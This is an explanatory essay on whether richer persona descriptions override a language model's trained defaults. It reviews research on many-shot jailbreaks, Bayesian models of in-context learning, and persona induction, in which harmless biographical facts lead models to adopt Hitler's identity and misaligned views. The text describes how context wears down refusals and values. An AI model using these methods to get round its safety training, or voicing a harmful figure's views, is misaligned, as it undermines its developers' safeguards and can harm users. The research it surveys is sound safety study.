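# Does a richer persona description override a language model's trained defaults?

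## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build assistants on these models, and most users meet only one character, which is polite and well informed, helps with most requests and refuses a few. The same model can also write as a pirate, a Victorian naturalist or a film villain if the text it is given describes one. Researchers use the term "persona" for the character a model speaks as, including its identity, voice, knowledge and values. People who build characters into products care how much of the assistant persona remains when someone describes another, and whether each added detail weakens it further. So do people who worry that a character could lead a model to act against its safety training.

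### Where the default character comes from

Developers train a model in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. To do this well, it has to keep track of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants. After pre-training, a model can continue text in many voices but has no settled voice of its own.

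A language model's trained default is how it behaves when nobody gives it a persona. Developers create this default during post-training. They take dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so.

Marks and his co-authors think this second stage changes less than one might suppose. Under *the persona selection model*, pre-training produces a probability distribution over personas, and each post-training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Hypotheses that predicted the approved reply gain weight, and those that predicted the opposite lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the text a model processes in use can shift it further. Marks and his co-authors explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. These prompts are full of examples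 in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, which together are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies.

Some of the supporting evidence is rather good. When researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports internal directions for character traits in OLMo-3 within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Post-training changed how the traits showed in behaviour but did not erase the directions.

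In the comments under *the persona selection model*, a reader objected that most of the evidence would have fitted the theory equally well if the results had been the opposite, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. One of the authors defended the evidence, and the reader conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. The objection still applies here, because the theory does not specify how much context it takes to change the Assistant's behaviour, so three sentences or three hundred would both fit. *The persona selection model* also leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains, and the essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls persona theory an incomplete model of AI behaviour, both now and in future.

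### How context reaches the model

Persona context is everything in the prompt or conversation that specifies which persona the model should take on. A short example is "You are a pirate captain." Persona context is often in the system prompt, the instructions that an application's developer places before the conversation.

Context can also change a model's behaviour without any instruction. In-context learning is a change in behaviour caused by material in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. For example, if a prompt contains ten questions answered as a pirate would answer them, the model may well answer an eleventh in the same way.

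Activations are the numbers a model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text. Researchers can add to them to change the model's behaviour (steering) or read them, for instance with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from the activations whether a statement is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used probes on models that were speaking as historical figures. Prompted models asserted the outdated beliefs of the period, but the probes showed little change in how the models represented truth internally, so what a model says in character is a poor guide to what has changed inside it.

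### What "richer" can mean

The independent variable is the amount of persona context, which experimenters have measured in several ways. Some count biographical facts, words, or attributes such as age, education and profession. Some turn a list into the story of a person with a past and a few inner tensions. Others count conversation turns, so the model's own earlier replies become part of the context.

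Richer persona descriptions usually have more attributes and are also longer, but experiments can vary the two separately. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) started with personas made of age and gender only, then added attributes such as education, decision style and background. In one Qwen model, the average distance between the internal representations of different personas shrank from 14.38 to 5.90, so the richer personas were harder to tell apart. Large changes in prompt length left the representations fairly stable. Results about attributes therefore shouldn't be read as results about length, even when the fuller profile is also longer.

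*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) uses biographies of several paragraphs because, it argues, a bare job title invites the model to react to the keyword, whereas a life story leaves the model to infer how such a person would behave.

### What "default" can mean

Suppose a system prompt tells a model to play a pirate captain. The model gives a pirate's name and talks like a pirate. When a user asks which household chemicals would poison a rival crew, the model refuses, still speaking as the captain. The persona has changed the model's identity and style but not its refusal to help with poisoning.

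Something close to this happens in practice. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 biographical examples pointing to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The model answered as Voldemort when asked who it was, but when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it apologised and declined in the assistant's ordinary voice.

At least five defaults need to be measured separately: identity, style, factual accuracy, values (the answers a model gives to moral questions) and refusals. Even closely related measures can give different results. Sturgeon and colleagues used a system prompt to give Llama 3.3 70B the persona of a historical figure. The model identified as that figure every time, but a second model rated its open-ended answers about the world only 59 out of 100 for being in character. Further training on in-character examples gave about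 the same identity score and raised the in-character rating to 87.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It defines a persona by the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes, and it requires the values to be consistent, though the behaviour may vary. By that definition, a single refusal from the pirate captain cannot show whether the model has adopted the persona of a pirate with scruples or has kept the assistant's values and changed only its style.

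An unchanged default also proves little by itself. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a test with paired tasks, in which a persona's appetite for risk should affect which sales region it takes on but not which colour of phone case it picks. A model that ignored the persona entirely would also keep its colour choice. Likewise, before concluding that a refusal survived the persona, researchers need to check in the same set-up that the model adopted the persona.

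### Four shapes the curve could take

A dose-response curve plots a behaviour against the dose. Four shapes are worth having in mind.

- Steady decline, where each addition weakens the default by about the same amount. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) reports something of this kind for style: the more persona attributes a prompt contained, the more the models worked persona details into replies where they did not belong.
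- A sudden switch. Little happens at first, then the default gives way within a narrow range around the threshold, the dose at which persona behaviour becomes as likely as default behaviour. Kim, Berczi and Ududec found an S-shaped curve for identity across nine personas and thirteen models, with the 50% mark falling somewhere between 3 and 10 biographical facts.
- An early ceiling, where the first sentence does most of the work. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, measured 71.6% on a multiple-choice knowledge test with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest.
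- Reversal, where extra detail undoes part of the effect. The shrinking distances in the work of Bhattacharyya and colleagues hint at this, though they compared personas with each other and not with the default assistant.

A gradual change and a sudden switch can be the same process measured on two different scales. Suppose the odds of a persona answer start at 1 to 1,000 and each added fact multiplies them by ten. The probability then runs 0.1%, 1%, 9%, 50%, 91%, 99%, which looks like a switch on a chart. But the log odds, the logarithm of the probability of a persona answer divided by the probability of any other answer, rise by the same amount with each fact. An abrupt change in behaviour therefore doesn't show that the fact added just before it was special. An experiment that tests only two or three different numbers of facts could easily miss the steep part of the curve or mistake it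 for the whole.

### What "systematic" would require

If richer persona context systematically overrides trained defaults, the effect should run in the same direction across models, personas and defaults when prompt length and persona content are controlled. This is a demanding standard, and some results already suggest that it isn't met.

Whether a richer persona weakens or strengthens a trained default depends on the default. Hu and colleagues found that personas lowered accuracy, but in the same experiments a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. The long version of this persona raised the rate about twice as much as the shortest, so the richer description strengthened a trained behaviour.

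The same persona can also affect models differently. As a control, Salomon and colleagues included a research librarian called Linnea, whose biography matched the others in length but didn't mention engineering. When asked for code, Claude Opus 4.8 put an in-character disclaimer in 55 of 60 replies and wrote no code in 12, and its average score on the coding tests fell from 0.92 to 0.67. Given the same biography, GPT-5.5 wrote the code. The researchers counted the disclaimers only after noticing them, but their pre-registered test also found that persona effects differed between the two models. The control persona had the largest effect on correctness in the study, which suggests that it is hard to write a description with no implications.

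Tests need to control for prompt length because a long prompt can change refusal rates even without a persona. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful tasks with random tokens. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell well below its initial rate of about 80%. The type of padding also matters. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 59.1% on a knowledge test with no filler and 57.5% after about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, but only 36.0% when the filler was blank space.

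Irrelevant details in a persona can also lower a model's accuracy. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told models their name or favourite colour before setting them unrelated problems, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. A drop under a rich pirate biography is therefore weak evidence that the pirate character caused it. Sturgeon and colleagues used a better comparison, testing neutral facts of the same length and biographical facts mixed together from several people. Neither reproduced the pattern their probes had found with facts about one person, which suggests that the pattern depended on the facts forming a coherent character.

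### Three competing answers

One answer is that context accumulates as evidence against the default. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) treat a model as starting with a low prior belief in an unusual persona, which rises as it sees more examples. If they are right, a default that is hard to override has a high threshold, and enough consistent material will usually reach it.

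Others would say that a short instruction has nearly all the effect of a long one. Berczi and colleagues found that a two-sentence system prompt made GPT-4.1 adopt Voldemort's identity at least as deeply as additional training on the character did. If that result is typical, the effect should level off almost immediately as the description gets longer, and a ten-page biography would mostly add detail without overriding more of the model's defaults.

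The remaining answer is that training would determine how far any context can move a model from its defaults. Under the same kind of system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 for depth of adoption, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.96. Developers may be able to increase resistance further. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes training meant to make a chosen persona hard to elicit even when the system prompt asks for it. However, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant. Training is also unlikely to make a model equally resistant to every persona. One Claude model largely declined to be Voldemort, and another adopted a librarian persona more readily than GPT-5.5 did. These were different models in different experiments, but the results fit the guess that safety training makes models resist villainous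 personas and has little effect on harmless ones such as librarians.

The three answers can all be partly true. In Bayesian terms, an instruction is very strong evidence, and training sets the prior it has to overcome. The answers differ on what happens as the persona description gets richer. If evidence accumulates, adding facts after a short instruction should keep changing the model's values and refusals as well as its identity. If the instruction accounts for nearly all of the effect, the added facts should change little. If training sets the limit, a model that keeps its defaults after ten facts should also keep them after a hundred.

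## Repeated examples of a trait: a model of how context outweighs the default

To test whether evidence for a persona accumulates, Bigelow and colleagues used one of the simplest possible persona contexts, a list of questions already answered as a particular character would answer them. Each question asks the model whether it would say a given statement. For example, a psychopathic character answers "Yes" to a statement about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants. The character answers "No" to half the statements in each set, so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

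The researchers ask a new question after the examples and record the probability of the character's answer. They tested five traits that go against models' usual answers: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and averaged the results for each number over 100 random selections of examples. Most of the work used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They checked the results on two other small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

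"Richer" here means more examples of a single trait, and the default is the model's usual answer about itself. The model gets no instruction to play anyone. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model that answers like a psychopath would then help with something harmful.

Bigelow and his co-authors wanted to see the whole curve, so they picked sets of statements on which they expected models to come close to 100% within 128 examples. Because of this selection, their experiments show how a default gives way but not how many defaults would.

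### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule specifies how much evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. The usual argument that a text predictor would behave as if it followed this rule starts with pre-training, where a model predicts better if it infers from the earlier words what kind of document it is in. A prompt is also a document, so on this account in-context learning is mostly selecting a character, task or format already learned in pre-training, with the examples as evidence about which one.

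Write c for the character, c′ for everything else the model might be (including the default assistant) and x for the examples. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the odds that the character is answering, after the model has processed the examples. The first factor on the right is the odds before any examples, which come from training. The second is the probability of the examples if the character is answering, divided by their probability otherwise. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log odds after the examples equal the log odds before them plus the log of the second factor, called the weight of the evidence.

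Bigelow and colleagues call the resulting probability the model's "belief" in the character. They infer it from the model's answers, and "belief" here needn't imply anything like conviction.

### From Bayes' rule to a threshold

Every example in these prompts fits the character, but in real models the total evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, N. Earlier studies of long prompts had found that further examples help less and less, following a power law. Bigelow and his co-authors therefore start with evidence proportional to N, as if every example counted equally, and multiply it by a discount, N^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The total then grows as γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant that reflects how strongly the examples indicate the character.

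They also wanted to cover steering. To build a steering vector, they took the model's average activations on the character's answers and subtracted the average on the opposite answers. They then added this difference, multiplied by a strength m, at one layer of the network. Their argument is that such a push shifts the log odds by a fixed amount whatever the prompt contains, just as a different starting point would. The full formula is:

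log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the trained starting point, which is well below zero for a character the model normally disowns, and a converts the strength of the push into log odds. Without steering, m is zero and the first term disappears. The probability of the character's answer is then 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). (An earlier equation in the paper has the signs the other way round, so that examples would lower the probability. The version here is the one the researchers fitted.)

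Converting log odds to probability produces the S-shaped curve, because the same rise in log odds changes the probability most around 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. Evidence can therefore build up for a long time while the model's answers barely change.

The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a real model. They are for γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, so the log odds are b plus the square root of N.

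| Number of examples | Probability of the character's answer if b = −4 | Probability if b = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 50% | 2% |
| 36 | 88% | 12% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 88% |

In the middle column, the first 4 examples add 2 to the log odds, the next 12 add another 2, and the next 20 add 2 more. Each later example adds less evidence than an early one, but the probability changes most between the 4th and 36th examples.

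The threshold is the number of examples at which the log odds reach zero:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.5 the outer exponent is 2, so doubling b from −4 to −8 quadruples the threshold from 16 examples to 64. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a default to last, but changes in the other direction also have a disproportionate effect. Raising b from −4 to −2 with a push on the activations would cut the threshold from 16 to 4, and so would using examples that each gave twice as much evidence.

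As long as γ is positive and α is below 1, the log odds rise without limit as examples are added, so enough examples will outweigh any starting point. Even a very low starting point of b = −50 would be outweighed at 2,500 examples with the numbers above. On this view, training affects how many examples it takes to override a default, but it cannot make a default impossible to override. However, this conclusion comes at least as much from the form the researchers chose for the equation as from anything they measured.

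*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for this. It compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning (post-training on requests and good replies). Tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the behaviour came back. On the other hand, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) found that as models were trained harder towards one side of a disagreement about cultural values, they became worse at recognising which answer matched the other side. It tested instructions rather than lists of examples, but if the result carries over, heavy training could reduce γ as well as b.

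### How well the formula fits

For each model and trait, Bigelow and colleagues fitted four numbers (a, b, γ and α) to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. They left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and used the rest to predict the missing results. For Llama-3.1-8B, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, averaged over the five traits. Predicted and actual thresholds correlated at 0.97. Correlations were similar for the other two small models, and the lowest was 0.91, for the thresholds in Qwen-2.5-7B.

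The threshold result is probably the more impressive, because the steep part of the curve is harder to locate than the rest is to fit. Models take on these traits fairly quickly, so a good part of the data is close to 100%, where almost any rising curve will be roughly right.

The curve also fit traits outside the main five, though less closely. For traits that models already tend to affirm, such as an interest in science or music, the curve starts high, so only its upper part is visible, and the correlation fell to 0.87. Narcissism needed more examples than the other four main traits and responded less to small pushes on the activations, perhaps because its statements are weaker evidence for the character. Under very strong pushes the pattern broke down, and the model's answers moved towards chance even after many examples.

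The correlation of 0.98 was measured on held-out steering strengths, and every fit had already used all 25 example counts. This is good evidence that steering and examples add up in the way the formula describes, but it doesn't show whether a model's behaviour after a hundred examples could be predicted from its behaviour after ten.

Arora and colleagues ran a test of that kind, but only on small models they had trained on artificial data. They fitted a related Bayesian law and three rival curves to the first 5% of the points and compared the predictions for the other 95%. The Bayesian law had the lowest error, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the best rival. They then fitted all four curves to results from real models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and the curves performed similarly, with average errors from 0.160 to 0.168. They concluded that real models' behaviour is compatible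 with Bayesian inference, which does not show that the models perform it. The same caution applies to the belief dynamics formula, since many processes produce an S-shaped curve.

Measurements inside the models give firmer support. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, repeated the yes/no set-up with five personas. They first found a typical pattern of activations for each persona, then described the activations at the final question as a mixture of the five patterns. As the examples of one persona went from 0 to 128, its share of the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 20% to about 70%, while the others fell to 7% or 8% each. The share rose and fell with the log odds of the persona's answers, with a correlation of 0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers hadn't used those answers to work out the mixture,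 so the correlation isn't just the result of fitting a flexible curve to them.

They call this evidence qualitative because nobody knows the correct Bayesian probabilities for a real model. They also only observed these models' activations, and have not yet shown that changing a persona's share changes the answers.

In a side experiment, they gave Llama 32 statements, some typical of a psychopath and some of a person interested in science, and varied the proportions. The psychopath's share rose almost linearly with the proportion of psychopathic statements. Mixed context seems to leave the model somewhere in between, and most detailed descriptions of a person are mixed.

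### The same curve without a character

Bigelow and colleagues tried the formula on one task that involves no persona. The model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples swap the labels so that none keeps its usual meaning, which is the default here. The formula still predicted the results well (r = 0.96), although the model needed substantially more examples than it did for the personas.

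Swapped labels were harder to learn than personas, which suggests that the personas draw on something the model already has. Models normally deny having any of the five main traits, so the character's answer is usually the opposite of the default answer. A model could therefore score highly by learning to reverse its usual answers, without taking on a character. If it were only doing that, swapped labels would probably be about as easy to learn. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence.

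*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) had earlier found that a model's size affects whether it follows flipped labels. Small models hardly changed their answers when the examples had the wrong labels. Large models followed the examples, and their accuracy against the true labels dropped well below 50%. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. Post-training seems to have made models less likely to follow such examples. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction-tuned models of every size failed to follow flipped labels. Further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels partly restored the ability, even though that training included no flipped labels.

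The more recent *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) appears to contradict the belief dynamics results, but its main evidence doesn't support its conclusion. Krishna Kumar tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion weights with up to eight flipped examples, and concluded that models of this size can't override the meaning of a label. The main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate would be zero whatever the models did, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both.

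The paper's other figures are more informative. Llama-3.1-8B classified short film reviews correctly 90% of the time with no examples and 47% of the time after eight examples with flipped labels, when about half its answers followed those labels. This result may be the middle of an S-shaped curve, or the model may have been guessing. Eight examples are too few to tell, but the longer runs in the belief dynamics study, where the flipped behaviour eventually took hold, suggest the former.

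### Larger models

The formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the belief dynamics study, as well as it fitted the small models (r = 0.98). Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples, while the small models often needed more, so greater size didn't make the default harder to override. If larger models get more out of each example, γ rises with size and the threshold falls, unless post-training lowers the starting point enough to compensate.

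Worked examples can also counter a model's trained expectations about images. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures that conflict with what they learned in training, such as a peacock with three legs. Models often answer two when asked how many legs are visible. Sixteen worked examples raised accuracy on such pictures by 15.1 percentage points in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and by 27.2 points in one with 235 billion. The gains were smaller in models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed overall, although it fell by 6 or 7 points in the two larger models on the leg-counting task.

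The default in that study is an expectation about the world, and the examples steer the model towards an answer that the picture supports. A persona's examples have no such evidence behind them, and they work against answers that developers deliberately trained. The image results therefore show that larger models respond more to examples, but not that examples can change their values as easily as their expectations.

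In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often repeat a wrong answer after hearing a group give it. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested conformity in six current models by showing them other participants' answers before asking for their own choice. On the type of question with the largest effect, one other participant shifted the choice by 22 percentage points on average, and ten shifted it by 49. With ten participants, the shift ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

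Almost all of this effect appeared by the fifth participant, and going from five to ten changed the average by less than 3 points. That is hard to reconcile with a formula in which additional evidence always has an effect. One explanation is that ten people giving the same answer to the same question provide much less evidence than ten independent observations would, whereas a hundred different statements keep adding detail about a character. But there may also be defaults that this kind of context can't change. When the choice included the most distant alternative, no model shifted by more than 2 points. None of these models had a persona to adopt, so the study only gives us a reason to doubt that the curve always reaches its maximum.

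### From examples to descriptions

People who write personas usually describe someone, for example as a retired surgeon with a short temper, rather than supply a hundred answered questions. The model then has to work out how such a person would answer. The belief dynamics formula counts examples as interchangeable units, and it isn't obvious what would count as one example in a description. Ten sentences about the surgeon's career may give less evidence about her values than one sentence about how she treated her staff.

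Yan and colleagues calculate that, with five possible personas, a "Yes" to a statement only one of them would endorse gives about 2.3 bits of information about who is speaking. A "No" to a statement typical of another persona gives only about 0.3 bits, because the other three personas would also say "No". The researchers suggest this as a reason why plain lists of a persona's own statements worked better than questions and answers. With such lists and three personas to choose from, the right persona's share reached 95%.

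Continuous prose is even harder to model. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, gave a model stories one sentence at a time and asked after each sentence how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. The ratings went up and down with the plot. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. The researchers still think a Bayesian account can explain this, but they say the curve is difficult to model directly because evidence builds up in enormously different ways from text to text.

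That study also drops the assumption that only two concepts compete. Related emotions among the six were close together, and the model's ratings followed a path through this arrangement. Characters are presumably arranged by similarity too, so evidence for one cruel schemer is also evidence for several others. A formula that weighs one character against everything else leaves this out.

Prose in a character's voice may work as evidence for that character. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered a neutral question about looking at the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The researchers then measured how improbable each answer was to the same model under a prompt that didn't match the character. The text was improbable at first, then became steadily less so, approaching the level under the matching prompt. The researchers speculatively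 interpret this as the model moving from the assistant towards the character as evidence comes in. A simpler explanation might be that any distinctive style becomes easier to predict once there is some of it to copy.

Finally, the curve describes averages. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to the mean over 100 selections of examples, and they note that it fits such means better than the raw data. The average can be smooth even if each prompt switches abruptly, some after five examples and some after fifty. So if the average threshold is 16 examples, a developer can't assume that 8 are safe in a particular conversation.

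When Sturgeon and colleagues gave 32 biographical facts about a historical figure to Llama 3.3 70B, with no instruction to play anyone, the model took on the figure's identity 50.4% of the time. By the formula's definition, the threshold would be about 32 facts. But the rate was 80–100% for the more famous figures and zero for the more obscure ones, so the average is a poor guide to the threshold for any one figure.

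## Harmless biographical facts: how few are enough

Those 32 facts follow a method that researchers first used to show how easily a small set of training data can corrupt a model. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that match the life of Adolf Hitler. Each answer, such as Wagner for favourite music, is harmless and would fit plenty of other people. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the list, training it a little further on those examples, and the model began to behave like Hitler on subjects not on the list. The same paper describes the model that acted as if it were the nineteenth century after learning old bird names. The researchers call both results weird generalization, because training on a narrow subject changes behaviour far outside it.

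Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can't show what a prompt alone would do. In February 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put facts of this kind into the context without changing the weights, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. In their experiments, a richer description has more facts about one figure, and the defaults are the model's identity and its values, as far as values show in answers to open questions. The context includes no instruction to play anyone, no single fact identifies the figure, and none of the facts is a political or moral opinion.

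### One dictator, two models

The main experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. Each fact was a question with a first-person answer, such as one saying that the speaker was born in Austria near the German border. After a given number of facts, the researchers asked one more question, and they used a separate conversation for each of these final questions.

The researchers used five questions to test identity, asking for the model's full name, birthplace, mother's name, father's name and year of birth. They used five others to test values, asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, what it really thinks about women and men, what it would wish for, which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and what philosophical thoughts it has about humans and AIs. They asked each question 20 times, which gave 100 answers of each kind for each number of facts tested. Another model, GPT-4o-mini,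 judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and gave the values answers an alignment score from 0 to 100, where a high score means the answer fits the values of a well-behaved assistant.

Llama identified as Hitler half the time after about six biographical facts and nearly always by fifteen. The belief dynamics formula fits these rates well. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly, though its rate levelled off at about 90%.

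The identity score is the easier of the two to change, because its test questions cover the same sort of biographical detail that already fills the context. A model that merely continues the list of facts will name Hitler's mother. The facts don't cover the questions about values, so a change in those answers is more surprising.

Llama's alignment score fell as its identity score rose, but it isn't clear how far. Berczi and colleagues give a fall from about 92 to about 53 in their summary, but in the results they write that Llama reached only 20–30% alignment at 32 facts. These can't both be the average score for the same questions and the same number of facts. The lower figure might be the share of answers above some cut-off or come from a different run, but the researchers don't comment on the difference. The safer number is probably 53, because they use it again when they compare the five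 questions with a larger set. GPT-4.1 fell only to 70–80%, a much smaller loss than Llama's on either figure, even though it claimed to be Hitler about nine times in ten.

On the larger set of 38 questions, Llama's average fell from about 91 to about 74. The original five questions come from a test for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow when developers train a model on a narrow harmful task such as writing insecure code. The larger set adds questions about daily life, science and ethics, and AI and society. The persona had little effect on many of the added questions, especially those about AI and society. But the average on all the emergent misalignment questions in the larger set fell to about 68, so the effect doesn't depend on the choice of the original five.

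I expect a dictator's answers to be worst when a question lets him act like one, as the "ruler of the world" question does.

 The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on what the researchers ask.

### More figures and more models

In the later paper, Kim and colleagues call the effect persona induction, and they found the S-curve and the threshold of 3 to 10 facts across nine personas and thirteen models. Models fully adopted the personas of harmless figures with almost no misalignment. With harmful figures, they voiced the figure's characteristic views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%, though that maximum may not be typical across combinations of model and figure.

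Earlier work on misalignment from context relied on bad examples. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues found that narrow examples in the prompt led models from four families to give misaligned answers to innocent, unrelated questions. Kim and her co-authors found that misalignment spread similarly with no harmful behaviour in the prompt.

The harmless figures rule out a simple explanation of the Hitler result, that a model behaves badly whenever it stops speaking as the assistant. They don't show that the assistant's values remained, however, because a kindly scientist would answer most questions much as the assistant does.

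Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Their paper is about a defence, but they first measured an undefended 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, giving it 32 facts about each of 44 figures. The model averaged 93% for identity and 11 out of 100 for alignment across the 24 harmful figures, and 97% and 90 out of 100 across the 20 harmless ones.

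The scores for individual figures are more mixed. Gandhi and Marie Curie scored 100 for alignment, but Cleopatra scored 65, close to Genghis Khan's 58. Hitler scored zero, although the model claimed to be him in only half its identity answers, so a model can apparently express a figure's views without reliably giving his name. Each of these scores is based on only six answers. The questions may also be more closely related to the facts than those in the February experiment. The paper illustrates the attack with a speaker who led the German people and a question about whether to eliminate opposition.

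### Where a few facts are not enough

Sturgeon and colleagues used the same method on the same Llama model, but their curve rose much more slowly. Their worldview score is a judge's rating, from 0 to 100, of how much answers to open questions sound like the figure.

| Number of facts | Identity adoption | Worldview score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.4% | 4.9 |
| 8 | 15.2% | 7.2 |
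| 10 | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 15 | 37.3% | 25.5 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 | 50.4% | 30.4 |

The choice of figures probably explains most of the difference. Five of the fifteen personas were generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer, and no set of facts can lead a model to the name of someone who never existed. The curve flattens near 50% because adding facts has hardly any effect for the more obscure figures.

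The number of facts needed also varies by model. Berczi and colleagues found that it took more facts about Hitler to shift Qwen3-Next 80B than to shift Llama, and that GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. In *Personascope*, they found that even 32 facts barely moved Claude Haiku 4.5 from its usual behaviour. They suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training makes the model resistant, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by varying the training.

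Which model is more susceptible can depend on the figure. The Terminator is a killer in the film set in 1984 and a protector in the one set in 1995. With examples set in 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 44% of the time after a single example and levelled off at 70–79%. Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples, although it had adopted the Hitler persona more fully than GPT-4.1. With examples set in 1995, both models stayed between 2% and 8%. Berczi and colleagues suggest that how often a character appears in the pre-training data may matter, which would be hard to check for models whose data is secret.

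### Why the facts must point to someone

Three lists that had worked in fine-tuning produced essentially no change of persona when up to 90 examples from any one of them appeared in the context. One used archaic names for birds, another used the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia, and the third named only Israeli dishes. Fine-tuning on the city names had made GPT-4.1 behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s, and fine-tuning on the dishes had produced partisan answers to political questions.

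Berczi and his co-authors explain the successes and failures in Bayesian terms. A model given biographical facts could treat each answer as a separate oddity, or treat them all as the answers of one person. The second hypothesis explains all the answers at once, so each fact that fits makes it more probable relative to the first. But the model can only favour a person it learned about in pre-training. Bird names and dishes fit no particular person, so they give the model no persona to adopt.

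An invented example shows why so few facts might be enough. Suppose a model knows the biographies of a million people, and each fact rules out nine-tenths of those remaining. Six facts would leave one person. Each fact looks harmless because it does little to identify the person on its own. An AI assistant also has no birthplace or mother, so an answer that supplies one is evidence that the speaker isn't the assistant, whoever the person turns out to be.

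On this account, vaguer facts would raise the threshold. Evidence against the persona should slow the change, and Llama did take longer to adopt the Hitler persona when the researchers added ordinary assistant answers to the context. One reader of the post wondered whether a robot would be harder to change this way, since its cameras and microphones would constantly supply evidence that it wasn't Hitler.

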